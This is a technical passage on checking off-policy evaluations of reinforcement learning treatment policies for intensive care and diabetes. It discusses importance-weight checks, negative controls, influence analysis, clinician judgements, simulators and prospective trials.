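Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared their strict bound with a bootstrap on artificial skewed data. The strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, although the chosen confidence level allowed errors 5% of the time. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. This result gives only limited support for using the bootstrap on hospital data, because the standard deviation of the artificial data was 0.7 times the mean, while in the 13-step example it is about ten times.

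That paper calls an algorithm safe if it has at most a chosen probability of returning a policy whose average performance is below a chosen baseline. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm returns none. By this definition, a safe algorithm can return a policy that harms patients with diabetes, as long as its average performance is high enough.

### A valid calculation with a false conclusion

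These bounds allow only for sampling error, unlike the sensitivity bounds for hidden factors. In the earlier example where hidden severity reversed a comparison, never treating appeared to give 78% survival, but the true figure was 67.5%. Each untreated patient had a weight of 2, so with 10,000 patients Hoeffding's margin is about 2.4 percentage points and the lower bound is about 75.6%. This exceeds the clinicians' 72.5%, so the analyst would certify a policy that causes five more deaths per hundred patients than the clinicians' policy.

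### When a useful policy looks poor

To conclude that a policy is worse than current care, an analyst would need an upper bound on the policy's value that is below the clinicians' value. Failing to certify the policy isn't evidence that it is worse. Some common precautions also make good policies look worse than they are.

Clipping importance weights can make a beneficial policy look harmful. In the hypothetical ward with 12.4% mortality, giving everyone a vasopressor would reduce mortality to 12%. Clinicians treated only 10% of mild cases, so each treated mild patient should have a weight of 10. Capping the weights at 5 halves the influence of these patients, who seldom die, and raises the estimated mortality to 16.7%. The policy then appears to cause about four extra deaths per hundred patients. The same cap lowered the estimated mortality for never treating.

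Pessimistic value models are designed to lower their predictions where data are scarce. Suppose 18 of 20 patients survived after an unusual treatment, while survival with usual care is 79%. Subtracting two standard errors from the 90% survival rate gives about 77%, so the model ranks usual care higher. This may be a reasonable way to choose a treatment under uncertainty, but 77% isn't the best estimate of survival with the unusual treatment.

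Measuring a policy's quality by its agreement with clinicians creates a similar bias. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates a pessimistic learning method partly by how often it chooses the clinician's action and how closely its action probabilities match theirs. On these measures, a policy that corrected clinicians' mistakes would score lower than one that copied the clinicians exactly.

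Wrongly rejecting a policy also harms patients. If the policy would have cut sepsis mortality from 21% to 18%, a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients a year would lose 30 people a year whom it could have saved. These deaths would be hard to notice because they would look like the normal results of current care.

### Advice only where clinicians disagree

One way to get a more precise estimate is to let the policy differ from clinicians only where their own practice varies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, using 15,653 intensive care stays. They identified situations in which similar patients had received different treatments and grouped these situations into 19 "decision regions". In each region, the policy chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Everywhere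 else, it follows current practice.

They trained three policies with different rewards and scored them all on a combination of blood pressure and survival:

| Policy | Weighted estimate (higher is better) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

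When current practice is compared with itself, every trajectory has equal weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of trajectories, presumably 1,000 in each evaluation sample. The learned policies had effective sample sizes above 70% of that, while Zhang and colleagues cite a few hundred or less for other recent work on the same data. Capping weights at their 95th percentile may explain part of the difference.

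The gains are harder to interpret than the sample sizes. Death subtracted one point, and about 11% of patients died, so preventing every death would have gained at most about 0.11. Most of the survival-trained policy's 0.37 gain must therefore have come from the blood pressure score. That score was zero or negative and was added at every step, so shorter trajectories could also have raised the estimate.

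The restriction prevents the policy from discovering a treatment clinicians rarely use or correcting a mistake nearly all of them make. The study also leaves out doses and the choice of drug. Clinicians may treat apparently similar patients differently because of something the records don't show, so looking for cases where clinicians differ may also select for confounding. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients for whom the policy and clinicians disagreed, but found no explanation in them for the clinicians' specific choices.

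The way Zhang and colleagues defined actions may add another bias. They treated each continuous period a patient spent in a region as one decision and combined all the treatments given during it. Patients who recovered quickly had less time to receive treatment, so "no treatment" could partly be a sign of fast recovery. Two of the three policies recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment may have been futile for these patients, and say this needs further investigation. Clinicians could find and question this advice because there were only 19 regions. A high effective sample size would not have revealed it.

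In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez limit the choice of reward to those that lead to policies that perform close to past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from the available data. This could rule out unreasonable policies, but a reward that is easy to evaluate may not be the one that matters most to patients.

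### Which way the errors usually point

The directions in this table refer to a learned policy's estimated advantage over clinicians. Several errors can occur in the same study, and they may add up or partly cancel.

| Source of error | Likely direction | Condition that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing overlap, weighted importance sampling | Overstated for a policy that withholds treatment, because the sickest patients drop out | The policy gives everyone a treatment that clinicians reserve for the sickest |
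| Missing overlap, ordinary importance sampling | Understated when survival scores 1 and death 0 | The return counts deaths |
| Fitted probabilities too high for treatments the sickest patients received | Overstated if those patients do badly under the policy | The fitted probabilities are too low |
| Capped weights, weighted importance sampling | Overstated if the patients with the largest weights do badly | Those patients do well |
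| Mixing the policy with clinicians' practice | Understated for a better policy | The policy is worse than the clinicians', so its harm is understated |
| Direct Q estimate | Overstated, because the maximum favours positive errors | A pessimistic penalty exceeds the inflation |
| Value model with little data on the policy's actions | Overstated, because learning favours actions the model overrates | The records contain too few examples of late success |
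| Unrecorded severity | Overstated for a policy that treats less | The policy treats more, or clinicians favour patients with better prospects (but not both) |
| State averaged over the treatment window | Overstated for a policy that withholds a helpful drug | The drug worsens both the measurement and survival |
| Reporting the highest of many estimates | Overstated | No usual reversal, but testing on new patients removes the part due to chance |
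| Harm missing from the reward | Overstated | The missing outcome is a benefit |
| Using a lower confidence bound as the estimate | Understated | Confounding or another upward bias exceeds the margin |

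## Checks that expose a misleading estimate

Several of the most useful checks require only the records and the weights, and an analyst can run them in an afternoon. Some published estimates fail these checks, so it makes sense to run them first and bring in clinicians, simulators or new patients once the arithmetic looks sound.

### Arithmetic on the weights

The mean importance weight is the quickest place to start. If overlap holds and the action probabilities are right, it should be close to 1, both overall and within any group of patients who were alike on admission:

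$$\mathbb{E}_b[w \mid s_0] = 1$$

How close the mean importance weight should be to 1 depends on the spread of the weights. For 3,855 patients with 13-step stays and 70% agreement with the policy at each step, the mean has a standard error of 0.16, so a mean of 0.8 would be unremarkable but 0.4 would need an explanation.

The mean weight can be low because clinicians never treated some patients as the policy would, or did so too rarely for such cases to appear in the sample. In Doroudi and colleagues' problem with 2-step and 80-step cases, overlap holds, but a typical dataset would have a mean weight of about 0.5 because the long cases get almost no weight. Either way, the estimate leaves out part of the population. A high mean weight usually points to fitted probabilities that are too low.

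An overall mean weight of 1 can hide errors that cancel. In the hypothetical ward, where mortality under no treatment is 16%, the model that gave every patient a 74% chance of going untreated has a mean weight of exactly 1 but leads to a mortality estimate of 6.5%. Splitting the patients by severity reveals the error, because the mean weight is 1.22 for mild cases and 0.14 for severe ones.

The next check is how the weights are distributed across patients, which Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers always to examine. In practice, this means reporting the effective sample size, the largest share of the total weight held by one patient, and the weighted averages of age, severity and other admission measurements. If the weights are correct, these averages match those of the whole cohort, apart from chance. These checks can't reveal differences between patients that the hospital didn't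 record.

### Known and impossible values

The recorded outcomes give the value of the clinicians' own policy, so an estimator should be able to reproduce it. This check is uninformative for importance sampling if the same behaviour model supplies both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, because every weight is then 1. For fitted Q evaluation or a learned simulator, it can catch coding mistakes, inconsistent discounting and a badly fitted model. An evaluation can still pass despite missing overlap or poorly chosen time windows, because neither changes the clinicians' value. Raghu and colleagues' version is harder to pass because it uses one group of patients to predict the average return in another group that clinicians treated differently.

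Converting a policy's estimated value into a mortality rate takes a minute and would have raised doubts about the AI Clinician, whose estimated value of 84.5 implied almost no deaths. The check misses any error that leaves the estimate in a believable range. It also requires the reward scale, the discount factor and the average length of stay, which not every paper reports.

### Scoring policies that ought to fail

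A negative-control policy is one that clinicians are confident would do badly, such as giving nobody any drugs or giving everyone the maximum dose. The analyst scores it with the same code, estimator and patients as the learned policy. If it scores near or above the clinicians, a good score for the learned policy is weak evidence that the policy is good. Luo and colleagues criticise the field for leaving such baselines out.

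When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, it couldn't clearly separate a learned policy from no treatment. The learned policy looked successful because only its estimates were both fairly consistent and mostly above the clinicians' value. But the median estimates for random treatment and no treatment were not far from the learned policy's, and their ranges were very wide.

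A control policy that chooses randomly among reasonable doses may do little harm, so a good score for it isn't always a sign of error. Extreme policies overlap less with practice than most learned policies do, so an estimator might fail on them yet be adequate for a policy close to current care. A fairer control is the learned policy with one harmful change, such as withholding vasopressors from the sickest patients. If the change doesn't lower the estimate, the evaluation is insensitive to that serious harm.

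Passing a control check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a control can reveal errors that raise its own estimate but not errors that raise only the learned policy's. For example, choosing the best of 500 candidate policies inflates the winner's estimate without changing the controls' estimates.

### When estimators agree

Large disagreements between estimators are easy to interpret. Rhee estimated the stroke policy's gain with fitted Q evaluation and with a weighted doubly robust estimator whose weights were capped at 10. The two estimates differed by 0.055, about eight times the gain of 0.0069 from fitted Q evaluation.

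Rhee allows a difference of up to 0.02. After predicted prognosis was subtracted from the reward, the difference fell to 0.007, which passes. But this check can't confirm a gain as small as the adjusted one, 0.0033, because the remaining difference is about twice that gain and the tolerance is about three times the original gain.

Close agreement between estimators proves little if they share data and assumptions. In the example where hidden severity reversed a comparison, all the estimators gave the same wrong answer. Comparing estimates is more informative if the analyst changes something that could be causing the error. They could use records from a hospital with different prescribing habits, where sicker patients are not the ones who get the drug, or rebuild the dataset with the original timings.

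### Removing influential cases

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find the individual records on which an estimate depends. For fitted Q evaluation, the unit is a transition, meaning one recorded step with its state, action, reward and next state. The influence of transition j is the relative change in the estimate when the analyst deletes it:

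$$\tilde{I}_j = \frac{|\hat{V}_{-j} - \hat{V}|}{|\hat{V}|}$$

One check measures how much the value estimate changes when a single transition is deleted from the data. Refitting the model after every deletion would take far too long, but exact formulas give the same answer for two kinds of fitted Q model and several importance-sampling estimators. In experiments with this check, a transition counts as influential if deleting it changes the estimate by more than 5%. Sometimes an influential transition ends in a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment. The records then can't support an evaluation, and a clinician doesn't need to review the transition. In other cases, a clinician judges whether the transition is typical.

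They tried this on simulated cancer patients, with a policy of 15 months of chemotherapy followed by 15 months without:

| Situation | Error in estimated value | What the method highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Under 1% | Nothing |
| Too little data | 38% | A sequence that ended with no comparable patients |
| Somewhat variable patients | 8% | Transitions close to the expected course |
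| Extreme outliers | 23% | The outliers |

They then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on 346 intensive care stays with 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended the action clinicians had taken most often in the 50 most similar recorded states. The method highlighted six transitions, and an intensive care specialist traced two of them to likely recording problems. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure plunged but nobody treated it. The patient was alert and otherwise stable, so the specialist concluded that the reading was wrong or the dip too brief to matter. In the other, a patient deteriorated suddenly but treatment appeared only in the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After they corrected the two records, neither transition was influential.

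It's hard to say how much the corrections improved the estimate, since nobody knows the policy's true value. Correcting only influential records also leaves the same kinds of error in the other records. If many patients' records share a fault, deleting one of them barely changes the result, so influence analysis can't detect confounding or look-ahead bias that affects a whole dataset.

The 5% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because relative influence depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose 37 equally weighted patients match a policy and eight of them die. Removing one patient who died changes the estimate by 2.8%, which is below the threshold, if survival scores 1 and death 0, but by 7.7%, which is above it, if they score +100 and −100.

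### Asking clinicians about untried treatments

If nobody received a treatment, evaluators can still ask clinicians what they think would have happened with it. Tang and Wiens proposed this in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023). In tests on toy problems and a healthcare simulator, the method improved estimates even when the judgements were biased, noisy or incomplete.

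Judgements can make an estimate worse, depending on how they enter the calculation. *CANDOR* (2024) compares three doubly robust estimators that use them. With imperfect judgements, two of the three did worse than ignoring the judgements altogether. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) uses the safer design, in which judgements help fit the outcome model but only real outcomes enter the correction term. With overlap and correct action probabilities, even badly biased judgements then leave the estimate unbiased, though they can increase its variance.

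Xiang and colleagues work out when a judgement is worth having. Suppose n recorded patients in some state received a treatment, their outcomes have variance σ², and clinicians choose it there with probability π_b. Looking at that treatment alone, a first judgement does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le (1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right)$$

where ε is the average error of such judgements and Δ is how much more they vary than real outcomes. If ten patients received the treatment, 80% survive it, clinicians choose it 10% of the time and Δ is zero, one judgement helps even if the judges are wrong by almost 40 percentage points on average. But with an average error of 20 points, two judgements are best, and six or more are worse than none. If the average error is below about eight points, each further judgement helps.

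Spending a fixed budget this way cut the mean squared error by about 21% in a synthetic clinical problem with four sources of judgements, and by about 11% in an educational problem with three language models as the judges. *APRIL* (2025) also uses language models, because clinicians' time is expensive, and reports lower errors on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. These results are all for single decisions, and Xiang and colleagues list sequences of treatments and human judges in real settings as future work.

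The analyst can measure the judges' bias only by comparing their judgements with real outcomes, and there are none for a treatment nobody received. Judges who believe in current practice will probably be pessimistic about departures from it. I expect the judgements to be most useful as a warning that the data lack information about something important.

### Changing one measurement at a time

Clinicians can also test the policy itself by checking whether changing an input changes the recommendation in the expected direction, as Gottesman and colleagues suggest. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026), presented at a November 2026 symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association, turns this check into a "counterfactual clinical audit."

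Ren and Liao audited two agents trained on the MIMIC-III records. MedDT chooses treatment partly from the sequence of past treatments, while HCT-RL has several features meant to stop it from copying misleading patterns. In one test, they set each patient's lactate, which tends to rise as sepsis worsens, to 15 levels between two standard deviations below average and five above, without changing the other measurements. HCT-RL's treatment intensity rose with each increase in lactate, ending about 10% above where it started. MedDT reduced vasopressors as patients appeared to get sicker. Its treatment intensity fell to about 15% below its starting point at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the extreme.

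They suggest that very high lactate often coincides with a move to palliative care, when clinicians reduce treatment because they no longer expect the patient to recover, and that MedDT learned this association as if it were a rule for treating sepsis. This is plausible, and retraining the agent without patients who moved to palliative care would test it directly.

Fitted Q evaluation estimates value, so Ren and Liao aren't quite right to argue that it assesses only imitation and therefore can't detect the problem. But it could easily miss the problem. Many patients with very high lactate die whatever their dose, so outcomes in the records may differ little between more treatment and less.

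The audit takes little effort and doesn't rely on weights or a value model. But raising lactate without changing blood pressure can describe patients who rarely exist, and an agent's response to them may not matter much. The audit also tests only the direction of the response, so a 10% increase could pass even if it were far too small, and an agent that doubled every dose would also pass.

### Simulators with a known answer

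In a simulator, an analyst can run the entire evaluation on simulated records and compare the result with the policy's true value. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, provide one built from about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with 716 states and the usual 25 treatments. A patient's survival scores 1 and there is no discounting, so a policy's value is simply its survival rate:

| Policy | Survival | Average steps |
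|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78% | 9.5 |
| Clinicians' estimated policy | 78% | 9.2 |
| Best possible policy | 88% | 11.0 |
| Original records | 77% | 13.3 |

An estimator that gets these values badly wrong in a simulator this simple is unlikely to do better on a hospital's records. Getting them right is much weaker evidence that the estimator will work on those records, because the simulator's states contain everything that affects the next step, and it has no hidden confounders or badly timed measurements. Simulated stays are also about four steps shorter than real ones, even under the clinicians' policy.

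The simulator's handling of rare treatments is a more serious obstacle. If clinicians chose a treatment 20 times or fewer in some state, the simulator replaces its effect with the average effect of the more common treatments there. This avoids estimating effects from too little data, but withholding drugs from the sickest patients, which clinicians rarely do, may then be harmless in the simulator. This is partly why random treatment does as well there as the clinicians do. An evaluation method could therefore pass a test in ICU-Sepsis and still miss the error that Gottesman and colleagues found in real sepsis data. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

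Analysts can make the test harder by deleting a severity variable from the simulated records before the evaluation, or by removing every case in which a severe patient went untreated. They can also plant a known effect in real data. Rhee kept the stroke patients and their treatments but generated new outcomes with a statin effect of a chosen size. After correction for a baseline bias, the analysis recovered 74–77% of the planted effect. With no effect planted, it still estimated an effect of 0.026 Rankin points, about two-thirds the size of the smallest effect tested.

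### A six-step checklist

Rhee combines several checks into a list for clinical studies:

| Step | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q evaluation, and don't interpret a direct Q estimate alone if it is at least twice as large |
| 2 | Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the cohort before relying on importance sampling |
| 3 | Report an E-value for unrecorded confounding, as a necessary but not sufficient check |
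| 4 | Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation |
| 5 | Look for the same result with causal methods from outside reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Check whether the result is stable across subgroups |

Rhee applied the list to three widely cited studies, including the one that introduced the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q evaluation.

The numbers in the list are conventions. Rhee credits the 10% cut-off to a 2007 paper by Kang and Schafer, while the twofold ratio and the 0.02 tolerance for agreement appear to be Rhee's own choices. A percentage is an odd minimum because precision depends on the number of patients. For a mortality rate near 20%, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 10% of a 200-patient cohort (20 patients), but 0.6 points with 10% of the stroke cohort (almost 4,500 patients).

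Some of the steps are also weaker than they look. The stroke policy's apparent gain passed steps 1 and 3 before step 4 cast doubt on it. Step 4 is a useful test of estimation error, even though the theory behind it is mistaken. The list omits negative controls, the mean weight and any check on the timing of measurements. Rhee derived the list from a single Korean registry and says it still needs external validation.

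### The checks applied to mild and severe patients

The hypothetical hospital with equal numbers of mild and severe patients shows which checks work. Clinicians there treat half of the mild patients and all of the severe ones, so weighted importance sampling puts mortality under no treatment at 5% instead of 42.5%. The last column supposes that the hospital never recorded severity, so the analyst gives everyone a 25% chance of going untreated:

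| Check, for 1,000 patients | Severity recorded | Severity not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 0.5 (mild 1, severe 0): fails | 1: passes |
| Effective sample size | 250, or 25%: passes | 250, or 25%: passes |
| Severe patients' share of the weight | 0%, when they are half the cohort: fails | Unknown |
| Clinicians' mortality | 22.5%, correct: passes | 22.5%, correct: passes |
| Possible value | 5% is possible: passes | 5% is possible: passes |
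| Negative control | No treatment beats clinicians: fails | No treatment beats clinicians: fails |
| Comparing estimators | Weighted 5%, ordinary 2.5%, doubly robust 22.5%: fails | All 5%: passes |
| Influence of any one patient | Under 1%: passes | Under 1%: passes |
| Clinicians judge that 70% of severe patients would die untreated | Estimate rises to 37.5%: fails | Estimate stays at 5% |
| Raising severity in an audit | Dose stays at zero: fails | Not possible |

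If the records include severity, half a dozen checks reveal the error, and one of them, the mean importance weight, takes one line of code. If they don't, the negative control is the only calculation that helps. It works because clinicians already know that withholding the drug from everyone would be dangerous, so it would miss the same bias in the estimate for a less obviously dangerous policy.

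The clinicians' judgements make no difference in the last column because the correction term cancels them. Untreated patients make up a quarter of the cohort and each has a weight of 4, so if the outcome model predicts mortality m without treatment, the estimate is m + ¼ × 4 × (5% − m), which is 5% for any m. This cancellation protects the estimate from biased judgements, but it also prevents accurate ones from correcting the estimate when the weights are wrong. In that case, it's better to ask the clinicians directly whether the untreated patients were less ill.

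### Testing on current patients

The least intrusive prospective test is to run the program silently, so that it makes recommendations for current patients in real time but clinicians don't see them. This shows whether the program can handle late or missing measurements, and how often its advice would be alarming. It also rules out look-ahead bias, because the program can't use a reading that nobody has taken yet. If researchers ask clinicians why their choices differed from the program's, they may learn about confounders that the records leave out. But clinicians still choose every treatment, so silent running produces no outcomes under the new policy, and the analyst still has to rely on off-policy evaluation, though with better records.

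Silent running also can't show what happens when doctors see the advice. In a randomised experiment presented at AMIA, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six written sepsis cases. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of those decisions didn't change significantly, so it would be unwise to count on doctors to filter out bad recommendations.

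*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few programs to go through staged testing. The program recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and learned from the records of 12,981 people. The researchers first compared its doses for 40 past patients with those chosen by a panel of three specialists. Its doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, less than junior doctors' doses did (1.46) but more than senior doctors' (0.95). In a blinded comparison at another hospital, specialists preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Doctors then reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside and were willing to use 77.5% of them by the second review. Patients received the plans that their doctors adopted.

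The last stage was a trial that enrolled 16 patients for up to five days. Doctors could reject any recommendation but adopted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood glucose, but with 16 patients the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

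The trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital to improve their glucose control and ate standard meals, so they might have improved with ordinary dosing too. The results show that the program was feasible to use and caused no obvious harm over a few days.

The trial hardly tested the retrospective estimate. During development, weighted importance sampling, using a score for each glucose reading, had favoured the program over other methods. The trial compared patients with themselves a few days earlier, and doctors could override the program. Wang and colleagues don't compare the estimated value with the value patients obtained. They also plotted glucose control against the gap between the given and recommended doses. In sepsis, this kind of plot can make a useless policy look good.

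Several of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial of AI-assisted insulin dosing, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with senior endocrinologists. The difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. This trial is much stronger evidence about treatment than the 16-patient trial because it has a proper comparison.

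To test an off-policy estimate, researchers would need to publish the predicted difference before the trial, in the units of the trial's main outcome, and then check whether the result agreed. Glucose is a good outcome for this test because it responds within hours and each patient supplies many readings. A trial measuring sepsis deaths would need far more patients, about 2,700 in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 21% to 18% with 80% power.
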